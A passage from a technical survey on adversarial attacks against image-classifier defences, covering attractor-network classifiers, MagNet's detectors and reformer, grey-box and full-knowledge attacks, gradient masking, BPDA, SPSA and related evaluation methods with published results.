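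Kupeev and Nitzany note that a high index requires distance between training images of different classes but is not guaranteed by it. They sketch hypothetical basins in which the training images are far apart but nearly every image is within T of a basin with another label. *Self-orthogonalizing attractor neural networks emerging from the free energy principle* (2025) offers some theoretical support for the value of separation, though for a different kind of attractor network. It reports that a perturbation δ changes the energy difference between two attractors σ and σ′ by about −δ·(σ − σ′), and that the attacker needs the largest perturbation if the attractors are orthogonal. An autoencoder's passes need not follow an energy function, so the result does not carry over directly.

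The argument looks best if the basins are simply the regions closest to each training image. Radhakrishnan and colleagues conjecture that something like this may hold in high dimensions. Let an image be at distance d₁ from its nearest training image a, and at distance d₂ from a training image b of another class. Its distance to the border between them is then

(d₂² − d₁²) / (2‖a − b‖)

Suppose a and b are 8 apart. The training image a is then 4 from the border, but a new image 6 from a and 7 from b is only about 0.8 from the border. Even in this favourable case, wide separation between training images protects them far better than it protects new images.

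Whether a radius of 0.8 is enough depends on the attack budget. Changing all 784 pixels by ε gives a perturbation of length 28ε, so a ball of that radius covers an L∞ budget of about 7/255. The FGSM attack on MNIST with ε = 0.25 can produce perturbations of length 7.

### Why recovery from noise is weak evidence

High recovery rates in tests with random noise, such as Jiang and Pehlevan's, are easily mistaken for a large distance to the border.

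Suppose the border is flat and 0.3 away from an MNIST image. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel has a length of about 0.1 × √784 = 2.8, more than nine times the distance to the border. But only the component of the noise perpendicular to the border affects whether the image crosses it, and that component is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. The image crosses only if this component exceeds three standard deviations towards the border, which happens about 0.13% of the time. A test with 100 noisy copies would therefore have an 87% chance of finding no failures. An attacker who moves the image straight towards the border always crosses it with a change just over 0.3.

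*Robustness of classifiers* (2016) shows that, if the border is not too strongly curved, the random noise needed to change a label is about √d times as long as the shortest perturbation that changes it, where d is the number of input entries. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, 2018) derives the same scaling for Gaussian and uniform noise with linear and nearly flat borders. The factor is 28 for MNIST and about 111 for colour images of 64 by 64 pixels. Even if an attacker can only choose the best direction within a random subspace of m dimensions, the factor falls to √(d/m). For MNIST, a random subspace of 49 dimensions reduces it from 28 to 4.

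The terminology in this area can obscure the difference between random and adversarial corruption. In *Deterministic versus stochastic dynamical classifiers*, Chicchi, Fanelli and colleagues (2024) built a classifier that sends each input to an attractor planted for its class. They report that a version with internal noise withstands "random adversarial attacks". These attacks are random corruptions, so the result concerns robustness to noise and doesn't establish how far an input is from the nearest basin border.

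Alipour and SeyyedSalehi (2024), in *Robust Image Classification in the Presence of Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Samples*, came closer to a real test. They trained an autoencoder on MNIST with an extra loss term, half the sum of the squared entries of the Jacobian, to turn the training images into attractors. A classification layer takes the code as input. Under FGSM with large perturbations, the network classified 87.13% of the test digits correctly.

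However, FGSM is a weak test of such a network. Inside a basin, the gradient through many passes is nearly useless, while the gradient through a single pass does not account for the later passes. A stronger attack might lower the 87.13% figure substantially. The extra loss term limits how much a pass stretches errors right next to a training image, but the basin's border can still be close to that image.

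### Larger training sets

Kupeev and Nitzany restrict their argument to small training sets, and their own had 5 to 50 images per digit. They give the limits of memorisation as the reason, citing experiments with up to several hundred images, although Radhakrishnan and colleagues also stored 2,000 MNIST digits. Enlarging the training set also makes the condition for a high index harder to meet, because adding images can reduce the smallest distance between two classes but never increase it. Yet the classifier needs more examples to label new images correctly.

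Experiments with diffusion models indicate what may happen beyond the limit. Pham (2026), in *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, trained such models on increasingly large subsets of MNIST, FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10 and a collection of church photographs. With few training images, the models stored them as attractors with large basins. As the sets grew, these basins shrank to about the size of those around spurious attractors. Spurious attractors were most common around the transition from memorisation to generalisation, which came at about 4,900 training images for the church photographs. Larger networks could memorise more images before this transition.

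According to Pham, still more data produces a continuous surface of low-energy images instead of isolated attractors. The basin argument then no longer applies, because if neighbouring images on the surface are all nearly stable, a perturbation along the surface can survive the passes.

Memorisation can also be incomplete at intermediate sizes. The models in *Early Signatures of Memorization in Diffusion Models via Basin Geometry* were trained on only 4,096 portraits or 8,192 CIFAR-10 pictures, yet they often lost the training image they started from. Both studies concern diffusion models, so the numbers do not apply to iterated autoencoders, but the pattern is a reason for caution about extending the argument from 50 images to 50,000.

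### Measuring the distance to the border

Testing the conjecture requires measuring how far correctly classified test images are from the nearest image with another label. One can find a point on the border by drawing a line from a test image to any image with a different label and repeatedly halving the interval in which the label changes. Twenty halvings locate the change to within a millionth of the line's length. A search can then vary the direction and keep the closest border points. This method uses only labels, so flat gradients do not hinder it, but each label may require 100 passes.

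*Dense Associative Memory is Robust to Adversarial Inputs* (2017) describes a related procedure for another memory network. The procedure changes an image until the scores for two classes are equal, which places the image exactly on the decision boundary. FGSM, by contrast, may stop short of the boundary or overshoot it.

Any such search gives only an upper limit on the distance, and a lower limit needs a proof. Suppose that a ball of radius r around a memorised image a lies in its basin, and that no pass stretches a distance by more than a factor L, with L at least 1. If k passes bring an image x to within s of a, where s is less than r, then every image closer to x than

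(r − s) / Lᵏ

also reaches a. In the cubic example, this proves a distance of 0.28 for the starting point 0.5, whose true distance to the border is 0.5. For deep networks the factor Lᵏ can grow so quickly that the proved distance is tiny, so it pays to use as few passes as possible in the proof.

A fair test would report, for several values of T, the share of test images that are classified correctly and are at least T from any input the classifier labels differently. It would count random labels as errors when they are wrong. It should also include a plain nearest-neighbour classifier with the same training images, because the attractor classifier may be doing the same thing with more computation. If the search finds label changes at distances well below T for most test images, the index is low for that network, even if its training images are well separated.

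## MagNet under attacks built without its parameters

MagNet sends each image through an autoencoder only once, and no proof supports it. Unlike the attractor classifier, however, it has been tested against real attacks by its designers and at least three other groups. Most of these attackers did not use the autoencoders' trained parameters. They either ignored the defence or trained copies of it.

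### Detectors and a reformer

Meng and Chen see two reasons why a classifier mislabels an adversarial image. The image may be so far from all natural images that no class fits, yet the classifier has to pick one. Or it may be close to natural images, in a region where the classifier generalises badly. MagNet therefore uses detectors to reject images far from natural ones and a reformer to move the remaining images closer to them. Training MagNet requires only clean images.

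One type of detector measures the reconstruction error

E(x) = ‖x − f(x)‖ₚ

where f is an autoencoder and p is 1 or 2. With p = 1 the detector adds up the absolute changes in all pixels, and with p = 2 large changes in a few pixels count for more. The detector rejects an image if E(x) exceeds a threshold. Meng and Chen set this threshold on clean validation images, so that a detector rejects at most 0.1% of them on MNIST and 0.5% on CIFAR-10.

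Some adversarial images have a small reconstruction error, so a second type of detector compares the classifier's output before and after the pass. Let P be the class probabilities for x and Q those for f(x). The detector computes their Jensen-Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M)

where M = ½(P + Q) and KL(P, M) = Σᵢ Pᵢ log(Pᵢ/Mᵢ). The divergence is 0 if P and Q are equal and at most log 2, about 0.69. A pass hardly changes a natural image, so a large divergence is suspicious. If the classifier is very confident of the same class both times, however, the divergence is almost zero whatever happened to the logits. The detector therefore divides the logits by a temperature T before applying softmax. The CIFAR-10 version of MagNet has two such detectors, with T = 10 and T = 40 and a limit of 1% on clean rejections. The MNIST version has none.

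An image that passes every detector goes once through the reformer, which is also an autoencoder, and then to the classifier. To keep attackers guessing, MagNet can hold several autoencoders and pick one at random for each session or even each image. Meng and Chen train n of them together with the loss

Σᵢ MSE(x, fᵢ(x)) − α Σᵢ MSE(fᵢ(x), f̄(x))

where MSE is the mean squared error and f̄(x) the average of the n reconstructions. The second sum rewards the autoencoders for disagreeing, and a larger α buys more disagreement at the price of worse reconstructions.

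### One image through the system

In this example, an attacker changes a photograph of a cat until the classifier labels it "dog". The changed photograph's reconstruction error is below the threshold, only the classes cat and dog matter, and the divergence detector uses T = 10 and a threshold of 0.02. The table shows three versions of the attack, with invented numbers. The lead is the logit of "dog" minus the logit of "cat".

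| Attack | Lead before the pass | Lead after the pass | Divergence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1 | −5 | 0.011 | Accepted, labelled cat |
| Medium | 10 | 2 | 0.018 | Accepted, labelled dog |
| Strong | 40 | 15 | 0.043 | Rejected |

The reformer undoes the weak attack but not the strong one. For the strong attack, the autoencoder pass still lowers the wrong class's lead enough for the detector to flag the image, although without the temperature the divergence would be only about 10⁻⁷. The medium attack gets past both, because the reformer can't undo it and the divergence is too small for the detector to flag.

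Meng and Chen found the same gap on CIFAR-10 when they varied κ, the confidence setting of Carlini and Wagner's attack, from 0 to 100. MagNet did worst in the middle of the range, where it still stopped more than 80% of the attacks.

### Meng and Chen's own tests

Meng and Chen count an adversarial image as a success for MagNet if a detector rejects it or the classifier labels it correctly, so their figures are not robust accuracy in the usual sense. On clean images, where a rejection counts as an error, MagNet lowered accuracy from 99.4% to 99.1% on MNIST and from 90.6% to 86.8% on CIFAR-10.

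The next table gives the results for ten attacks built without MagNet's parameters. The iterative attack repeats FGSM in small steps, and DeepFool moves the image toward the nearest decision boundary. The L0 norm counts changed pixels.

| Unaware attack | MNIST, bare classifier | MNIST, MagNet | CIFAR-10, bare classifier | CIFAR-10, MagNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, smaller budget | 96.8% | 100.0% | 46.0% | 99.9% |
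| FGSM, larger budget | 91.1% | 100.0% | 40.5% | 100.0% |
| Iterative L∞, smaller budget | 95.2% | 100.0% | 28.6% | 96.0% |
| Iterative L∞, larger budget | 72.0% | 100.0% | 11.1% | 99.9% |
| Iterative L2, smaller budget | 86.7% | 99.2% | 18.4% | 76.3% |
| Iterative L2, larger budget | 76.6% | 100.0% | 6.6% | 83.3% |
| DeepFool L∞ | 19.1% | 99.4% | 4.5% | 93.4% |
| Carlini and Wagner L2 | 0.0% | 99.5% | 0.0% | 93.7% |
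| Carlini and Wagner L∞ | 0.0% | 99.8% | 0.0% | 83.0% |
| Carlini and Wagner L0 | 0.0% | 92.0% | 0.0% | 77.5% |

MagNet scored above 99% on nine of the ten MNIST attacks, but six of the ten were so weak that the classifier without MagNet still got 72% to 97% of the images right. The larger L∞ budget on MNIST was 0.01, or about two and a half brightness steps, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues used 0.25.

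MagNet also tended to do better against attacks with larger budgets. On CIFAR-10, its score under the iterative L2 attack rose from 76.3% to 83.3% when the budget doubled. True robustness cannot rise with the budget, because an attacker need not use all of it. These attacks did use all of it, which made their images easier to detect. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a set of guidelines for such tests, recommends checking that accuracy falls to the level of random guessing when the distortion is high.

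The scoring rule also favours strict detectors. In *Random Spiking and Systematic Evaluation of Defenses Against Adversarial Examples*, Ge, Chau and colleagues (2018) added random noise to clean MNIST digits. Once the noise exceeded 1 in the L2 norm, or about nine brightness steps per pixel, MagNet rejected most of the digits. With JPEG compression at quality 70, only about half the digits kept their original prediction. Ge and colleagues do not call this a weakness, since MagNet is supposed to detect altered images. But a detector that rejects nearly every altered digit will score close to 100% under Meng and Chen's rule even if it cannot tell an attack from harmless noise. The rejection rate can also be chosen. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026), which still uses MagNet for comparison, sets its false-positive rate at 15%.

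Meng and Chen also tested an attacker with full knowledge of the reformer and classifier. They ran Carlini and Wagner's attack on the two together, and the combined system misclassified every resulting image.

They then tested choosing an autoencoder at random on CIFAR-10, with eight autoencoders of the same design. The attack targeted one of the eight. MagNet's accuracy was practically 0% when it used that autoencoder and between 90.5% and 94.1% when it used any other. With a random choice, accuracy was about 81%, which is the average of the result near 0% and seven results near 92.5%. If MagNet draws a new autoencoder for every attempt, an attacker who keeps submitting the same image has a better than even chance of meeting the targeted one within six attempts.

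Meng and Chen removed the detectors from this test because the attack could handle only one network at a time, and this made the test harder for the defence. They also set κ to 0, which made it easier, because each image only just crossed the decision boundary of the system it targeted and a slightly different autoencoder could easily move it back. The high scores against mismatched autoencoders thus apply to attackers who prepare for one autoencoder and leave no margin. Meng and Chen acknowledge that their good results might reflect weak attacks.

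### An unaware attack that gets through

A different unaware attack was already enough to cause trouble. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples*, used an attack called EAD, which adds an L1 term to Carlini and Wagner's objective:

minimise c · g(x + δ) + ‖δ‖₂² + β‖δ‖₁

The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all entries. After each gradient step, EAD cancels every change no larger than β and shrinks the others by β. This concentrates the perturbation in the pixels that matter most to the classifier. With β = 0, EAD is Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack.

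Lu and colleagues attacked the undefended classifier on 1,000 correctly classified images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, then passed the attacked images through MagNet. At its best settings, EAD succeeded on 90.2% of the MNIST images and 79.8% of the CIFAR-10 images, compared with 10% and 52% for the L2 attack. EAD's successful perturbations were larger in the L2 norm, at about 2.8 against 1.5 on MNIST, but size alone does not explain the difference. When Lu and colleagues enlarged the L2 attack's perturbations by raising κ, its success rate never exceeded 10% on MNIST or 52% on CIFAR-10.

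On MNIST, strengthening MagNet with two divergence detectors reduced EAD's best success rate to 55.6%, but clean accuracy fell from 99.1% to 97.8%. On CIFAR-10, autoencoders with 256 filters per hidden layer instead of 3 resisted the L2 attack better, but EAD's success rate rose to 93.7%. This may be because a more capable autoencoder reproduces its input, including the perturbation, more faithfully.

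Lu and colleagues could not reproduce Meng and Chen's published results and attacked copies of MagNet they had trained themselves. These copies were probably weaker than the original, since the L2 attack succeeded against the CIFAR-10 copy 52% of the time, compared with less than 20% in Meng and Chen's tests. The absolute success rates may therefore be higher than they would be against the original MagNet. The comparison between the two attacks is more reliable, since both were tested on the same copies.

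### A grey-box attack with 32 copies

Carlini and Wagner attacked MagNet in the grey-box setting. They trained 32 autoencoders of their own, separate from the defender's 16, and looked for one perturbation that would beat all 32:

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c Σⱼ gⱼ(x + δ) + d Σⱼ max(Dⱼ(x + δ) − τⱼ, 0)

The term gⱼ is the classification loss g from their original attack, computed on the classifier's logits for the output of autoencoder j. Dⱼ is the score of detector j and τⱼ is its threshold, so the last sum penalises the image only for detectors that would reject it. The attack searches for suitable values of c and d and takes 10,000 gradient steps.

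Carlini and Wagner also added two safety margins. They set κ to 1, so that the chosen class had to win by a clear lead. And they made their own detectors stricter than the defender's, rejecting 1% of clean images instead of 0.1%, so that an image that passed their detectors would probably pass the defender's too.

The attack succeeded on 99% of the MNIST images and 100% of the CIFAR-10 images, with the target class drawn at random from the wrong classes. The attack has no fixed limit on distortion, so the distortion matters as much as the success rate. The mean L2 distortion with MagNet was 2.25 on MNIST and 0.45 on CIFAR-10, compared with 1.64 and 0.30 for the classifier alone. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, 0.45 is a change of about two brightness steps in each colour channel of each pixel. Carlini and Wagner did not tune the attack and expected that tuning would reduce the distortion.

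Ge and colleagues later reached a similar conclusion by attacking several copies of MagNet at once. They trained 16 MagNets for each image collection, built adversarial images against eight of them, and kept only images that also fooled at least five of seven others. The remaining MagNet served as the target. It often resisted images built against other defences but was vulnerable to images built against the other MagNets.

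Fooling eight MagNets at once took a mean L2 distortion of 2.68 on MNIST, compared with 2.50 for eight undefended classifiers. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 0.47 and 0.25, so MagNet nearly doubled the distortion needed, but the perturbations remained tiny.

Carlini and Wagner made a full-knowledge attack on APE-GAN, which replaces the autoencoder with a generator network that learns to clean images attacked with FGSM. The attack ran through the trained generator and always succeeded, with the mean distortion rising from 2.04 to 2.17 on MNIST and from 0.43 to 0.72 on CIFAR-10. Cleaning even helped the attacker, increasing the mean distance from the originals from 4.3 to 5.8 and making faint lines in the perturbation more pronounced. Carlini and Wagner do not say which images these two averages describe, and both are well above the distortions on MNIST and CIFAR-10, so they are better evidence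 of the direction of the effect than of its size.

### Why attacks transfer between copies

Meng and Chen compare their random choice of autoencoder to a secret key in cryptography. The comparison fails in an important way, because a separately trained autoencoder can reveal a lot about the one in use, while a wrong key normally reveals nothing about the message.

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, give a formula for how much. Suppose an attacker moves an image a short distance ε along the loss gradient of a copy. The loss of the real target then rises by about

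ε · ‖∇L‖ · cos θ

where ∇L is the target's gradient and θ the angle between the two gradients. Under full knowledge cos θ is 1. If it is 0.2, the attacker needs a perturbation five times as long for the same effect.

The gradients of two MagNets have much in common, because both run through the same classifier, whose parameters the attacker knows, and because any autoencoder that reproduces natural images well must preserve the changes that turn one natural image into another. In the toy case with pixels a, b and c, every good autoencoder must pass on a change in a, but its response to c depends on chance in training, and the copies can differ freely only in responses of this second kind.

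Averaging over many copies isolates the common part. As a simple model, let each gradient have length 1 and consist of a common part with squared length ρ and an individual part, and let all these parts be perpendicular to one another. The cosine between the average of n copies and an unseen copy is then

ρ / √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

With ρ = 0.2, this is 0.20 for one copy, 0.37 for eight and 0.42 for 32, and it cannot exceed 0.45 however many copies the attacker has. An attacker with 32 copies would need a perturbation about 2.4 times as long as under full knowledge, compared with five times for one copy. This value of ρ is only illustrative, and MagNet's real value is unknown. Training the autoencoders to disagree should lower ρ, but the common part cannot disappear as long as they all reconstruct natural images well.

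Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, treat separately trained networks as draws from one distribution. They derive an upper limit on how far an attack on N networks falls short of the most transferable one, and show that one part of this limit shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. Going from 8 networks to 32 would halve that part.

Attackers unaware of the defence also do better when they build perturbations against more networks. In *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) used up to 64 ordinary ImageNet classifiers at a budget of 8/255. The success rate on unseen classifiers grew roughly with the logarithm of the number attacked, so each doubling added about the same amount. The pattern also held for purifiers that the attack ignored. Against one of these, a denoising network called HGD,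 using larger sets of classifiers improved the success rate by more than 70%. A purifier that survives an unaware attack built on one classifier may therefore fail against an attack built on many.

### Reading a grey-box result

Carlini and Wagner (2017) point out in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* that if an unaware attack succeeds, a grey-box attacker can use it too, and that if the best full-knowledge attack fails, an attacker with less knowledge will also fail. A grey-box test is therefore informative only when the unaware attack fails and the full-knowledge attack succeeds, as Meng and Chen's own results had shown for MagNet.

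An attacker who knows all the parameters can submit the same image that succeeded in a grey-box attack. The distortions of 2.25 and 0.45 are therefore upper limits on what a full-knowledge attacker would need, and one who uses exact gradients through the autoencoder may need less.

A failed grey-box attack is much weaker evidence, since the attack may only have used too few copies or too small a safety margin. A failed transfer from the bare classifier is weaker still because, as Uesato and colleagues point out, the defended system may have different weaknesses from the original.

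*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends that tests assume, at a minimum, an attacker who knows the architecture and training algorithm and can query the system. Carlini and Wagner's attack on MagNet was close to this minimum, since it used the classifier's parameters but sent no trial images to the defender's system.

Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, object that average success rates exaggerate the danger, because an attacker who must not fail needs to know whether a particular image will work. They trained 100 MNIST classifiers that differed from the attacker's copy only in their random starting weights, and concluded that predicting this is practically impossible. But their adversarial images lay very close to the copy's decision boundary, where small differences between networks matter most. Carlini and Wagner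 required their images to fool 32 copies with a margin, and only about one in a hundred failed on MNIST. An attacker can also test each image on spare copies first, as Ge and colleagues did.

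## Attacks that go through the autoencoder and the classifier together

An autoencoder followed by a classifier is a single, longer neural network. An attacker who knows all its parameters can therefore compute the gradient, which shows how each input pixel affects the final score, without first attacking a substitute model. Attacks that use this gradient have often reduced the accuracy of single-pass purifiers to zero. Repeated passes can make the gradient useless even though adversarial images still exist, and some high published robustness figures come from attacks that stopped making progress for this reason.

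### The combined gradient

Let u = f(x) be the image after one pass, and J(x) the Jacobian of the pass. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to the original image is

∇ₓL = J(x)ᵀ ∇ᵤL(u, y)

The classifier supplies the factor on the right, which says how the rebuilt image should change to raise the loss. The autoencoder supplies J(x)ᵀ, which translates this into changes to the image the attacker controls. For n passes, with x₀ = x and xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ), there is one such factor per pass:

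∇ₓL = J(x₀)ᵀ J(x₁)ᵀ … J(xₙ₋₁)ᵀ ∇L(xₙ, y)

Standard software computes this product automatically. It runs the image forward, keeps the intermediate values, and carries the classifier's gradient back layer by layer. It never has to write out a Jacobian, which for a CIFAR-10 image would have about 9.4 million entries. Time and memory grow roughly in proportion to n.

In the toy case with pixels a, b and c, the gradient of the classifier's score is (1, 4, 0). The autoencoder discards b and adds three times c to a, so the combined gradient is (1, 0, 3). PGD can find the attack on a and c from the signs of this gradient alone.

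### Smaller perturbations on MNIST

Gu and Rigazio (2014) ran the first test of this kind in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*. They trained autoencoders with hidden layers of 256, 128 and 256 units to restore attacked MNIST digits to the originals and leave clean digits unchanged. For attacks on the classifier alone, the autoencoders cut the error rate on attacked digits from almost 100% to between 2.2% and 9.2%, even when they had been trained on attacks against a different classifier.

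They then attacked each autoencoder and classifier as one network, minimising

c‖r‖₂ + L(x + r, t)

where r is the perturbation, t the class the attacker wants, and c a constant set so that at least 99% of the attacks succeeded. The average distortion needed was lower than for the bare classifier in all four cases. It fell from 0.084 to 0.049 for the smallest network and from 0.095 to 0.038 for a convolutional one. Gu and Rigazio define distortion as the mean squared change per pixel, so on that definition the length of the perturbation fell by about a quarter to a third. They used one value of c for each network and did not search for the smallest perturbation of each image, which makes the averages rough.

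Their explanation is that the autoencoder is trained without knowledge of the classification task, so it adds blind spots of its own. A denoising autoencoder trained on Gaussian noise had the same weakness. However, cleaning does not always make attacks easier. In Carlini and Wagner's later attacks on MagNet and APE-GAN, the defences increased the distortion needed, though the attacks still succeeded.

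### The high-level guided denoiser

The clearest contrast between unaware and full-knowledge attacks comes from a purifier for ImageNet photographs. In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) first trained an ordinary denoiser to match the original image pixel by pixel. It predicts the perturbation and subtracts it, and direct connections from its encoder to its decoder let fine detail bypass the code. For perturbations of up to 16/255, it cut the average pixel error from 0.044 to 0.016. Yet the classifier got only 13.8% of the cleaned images right, compared with 14.4% without cleaning, because its layers amplified the small error that remained.

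Liao and colleagues therefore compared the classifier's logits instead of the pixels:

‖Z(D(x′)) − Z(x)‖₁

where x′ is the attacked image and x the original. Accuracy under the same attacks rose to 69.2%, while clean accuracy fell only from 76.7% to 76.2%. A version that compared an earlier layer of the classifier won the defence competition at the NIPS 2017 conference. It came first of 107 teams, against 156 attacks that other teams had submitted without knowing the defence.

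Liao and colleagues call some of their tests "white-box", but acknowledge in a footnote that these attacks ignore the denoiser. Uesato and colleagues reduced the accuracy of this defence from 75% to 0% by running PGD through the denoiser and classifier together. Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, repeated the test with the released code and parameters. Unmodified PGD at 4/255 again reduced accuracy to 0%, and it always succeeded in producing the class the attacker chose.

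An observation by Liao and colleagues may help explain this complete collapse. Their cleaned images contained more pixel noise than the attacked ones. The denoiser removed part of the attack's perturbation and added a new one that pushed the classifier back towards the right answer. This works only because the classifier is still highly sensitive to small changes, and an attacker with full knowledge can use the same sensitivity.

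### Gradient masking and stand-in gradients

End-to-end PGD fails when the combined gradient is missing or misleading, a problem called gradient masking. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* identifies three causes: steps such as rounding that have no useful derivative, random steps that give a different gradient each time, and long chains of computation that make gradients vanish or explode. The paper examines nine defences from a 2018 conference and finds masking in seven. Its attacks defeat six of the seven completely and the other partly.

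Its remedy for missing derivatives is backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. The attacker runs the real purifier g forward, but replaces it with a smooth stand-in when computing the gradient. The simplest stand-in is the identity. A purifier should leave natural images almost unchanged, so g(x) ≈ x, and its Jacobian can be approximated by the identity matrix:

∇ₓL(g(x), y) ≈ ∇ᵤL(u, y), with u = g(x)

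The attacker purifies the current image, computes the classifier's gradient at the purified image, and uses it to update the unpurified image. Each step is only approximately right, so BPDA usually needs more steps than an attack with exact gradients. The forward pass must use the real purifier. Against PixelDefend, which searches for a more probable image near the input, using the stand-in for both passes was completely ineffective. With the real purifier in the forward pass, BPDA reduced PixelDefend's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from a claimed 46% to 9% at a budget of about 8/255.

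BPDA can also miss a weakness. In the toy case, the identity stand-in returns the classifier's own gradient (1, 4, 0), so the attacker wastes effort on b and never changes c. The attack fails on all ten images, although the true robust accuracy is 10%. A failed BPDA attack is therefore weak evidence of robustness, especially if the exact gradient was available.

### Gradients near an attractor

Repeated passes create the third kind of masking. Once the image is close to an attractor, every further pass multiplies the gradient by nearly the same matrix Jᵀ, whose eigenvalues are all below one in absolute value. With an eigenvalue of 0.21, the highest in the ten-image network of Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 100 passes shrink a gradient by a factor of about 10⁶⁸. Single-precision arithmetic cannot represent positive numbers below about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the gradient is rounded to zero and PGD leaves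 the image unchanged.

With slower contraction, the gradient remains usable but may point in the wrong direction. With an eigenvalue of 0.9, 100 passes leave about 0.003% of the gradient, which PGD could still use because it needs only the signs. But repeated multiplication by Jᵀ turns almost any gradient towards the direction that shrinks most slowly. That direction depends on the autoencoder near the attractor and hardly at all on the classifier or the class the attacker wants. The attacker has to cross the border of the basin, and this direction need not point to the nearest part of it. The gradient becomes large only close to the border, as the slopes of the cubic example showed.

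The identity stand-in avoids zero gradients but is a poor fit for an attractor classifier. It is justified when g(x) ≈ x, but repeated passes replace an unseen digit with a training digit. Because every image in a basin ends at the same attractor, the stand-in also gives the same gradient throughout the basin, so the attack can only follow one straight line there.

A better option is to compute the gradient through fewer passes and then test the resulting images on the full defence. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) did this with a defence that takes 20 gradient steps on every input before classifying it. Images built against a five-step version reduced the full defence's accuracy to 61.1%, compared with 65.9% for images built against the classifier alone.

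An attacker can also use gradients from the intermediate images. If the purifier produces the images x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, the attacker averages the classifier's gradients at several of them instead of using only the gradient at xₙ. This pushes every intermediate image towards a wrong class. Croce and colleagues used this attack on a purifier that optimises each image until the classifier gives consistent outputs for two altered copies. With 1,000 steps, the attack reduced the defence's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 51.02% to 3.7%.

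Attackers can also do without gradients. Uesato and colleagues used a method called SPSA, which estimates the slope of a loss F from pairs of outputs:

g = v · [F(x + hv) − F(x − hv)] / 2h

Here h is a small step and v is a random vector with entries of 1 and −1. Averaging the estimate over many such vectors approximates the gradient. SPSA reduced PixelDefend's accuracy under attack from 75% to 10% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. It would be less effective against a fully converged attractor classifier, because if x + hv and x − hv lie in the same basin, both lead to the same attractor and the estimate is zero.

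The halving search for the basin border still works there because it needs only labels. Kupeev and Nitzany describe a case in which images exactly on a border stay on it after every pass and never reach an attractor, and they leave such images out of their analysis. An attacker can avoid this case by stepping slightly past the border into the basin on the other side.

### Restoring lost gradients

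Gradients can vanish in a single pass too. The Jacobian of a pass is J_dec J_enc, the decoder's Jacobian times the encoder's, and each of these is a product of the Jacobians of many layers. The singular values of a layer's Jacobian are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks inputs along certain perpendicular directions. If some are almost zero, the gradient along those directions vanishes before it reaches the input.

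Ramanaik, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Hidden Vulnerabilities in Autoencoders through Gradient Signal Restoration*, proposed an attack called GRILL to deal with this. Earlier attacks on autoencoders maximised either the change in the code or the change in the output, D. GRILL maximises

D · (D₁ + D₂ + … + Dₘ)

where Dₖ is the change after layer k and m the number of intermediate layers. By the product rule, the gradient is

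(D₁ + … + Dₘ) ∇D + D (∇D₁ + … + ∇Dₘ)

If ∇D vanishes in the later layers, the second part still provides a direction from the earlier layers. The factor D gives these directions more weight when the output is also changing. In a comparison on two networks, leaving out D weakened the attack.

GRILL's advantage over earlier attacks depended on the network. On NVAE, an autoencoder with several levels of codes and many near-zero singular values, GRILL increased the damage to the output by 38% to 57% over the strongest earlier attack in the comparison. On DiffAE, where the problem was confined to one layer, the increase was 14% to 16%. There was little or no increase on two of the three networks with milder problems. With an added defence that adjusts the code before decoding, the increase on NVAE reached 102%. For NVAE and DiffAE, the comparison included only earlier attacks that target the code,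 because running the decoder at every step took too much computation.

These experiments measure damage to reconstructions without a classifier, so they don't provide robust accuracy for any purifier. But they show that an autoencoder can look stable under a weak attack, and that gradients from intermediate layers can reveal the instability. Averaging over intermediate images is based on the same idea.

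### Purifiers without a derivative

Some designers treat a missing derivative as protection. Kalaria, Hazra and Chakrabarti (2022), in *Towards Adversarial Purification using Denoising AutoEncoders*, do not classify the autoencoder's output. They change the input in small steps so that its reconstruction error falls:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − α ∇‖xₖ − f(xₖ)‖²

They argue that this procedure is non-differentiable, so an attacker cannot attack it directly. In its basic form, however, it has a derivative almost everywhere. Each step uses a gradient of the autoencoder, and software can differentiate that gradient again. If the reconstruction error is small, the Jacobian of a step is approximately

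I − 2α(I − J)ᵀ(I − J)

Each step leaves a change as it is along directions the autoencoder preserves, and multiplies it by 1 − 2α along directions the autoencoder removes completely. With the published MNIST settings, α = 0.01 and 15 steps, about 74% of a change in the removed directions would remain. On this rough estimate, an attacker's gradient would pass through largely intact.

Even a purifier that truly has no derivative can be attacked. Uesato and colleagues point out that anyone can make a classifier non-differentiable, for example by outputting only the winning class, without removing any adversarial images. They tested JPEG compression, which involves rounding. Accuracy on ImageNet was 15% against attacks on the classifier alone at 2/255, and 0% when SPSA attacked the compression and classifier together. Athalye and Carlini used BPDA to reduce accuracy to 0% at 4/255 on Pixel Deflection,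 a defence that replaces random pixels with their neighbours and then denoises the image.

Kalaria and colleagues designed two attacks on their own method. One used a single pass of the autoencoder in place of the whole procedure. The other tried to fool the classifier while keeping the reconstruction error low, so that the purifier would change little. On CIFAR-10, the second attack was stronger and reduced accuracy to 50.7%, compared with about 70% under attacks that ignored the purifier. Classifying the autoencoder's output directly gave only 19.9% under the first attack. The stepwise method therefore did better than a single pass in these tests. However, neither attack followed the gradient through the actual steps or averaged over the intermediate images, so 50.7% is only an upper limit on the method's worst-case accuracy.

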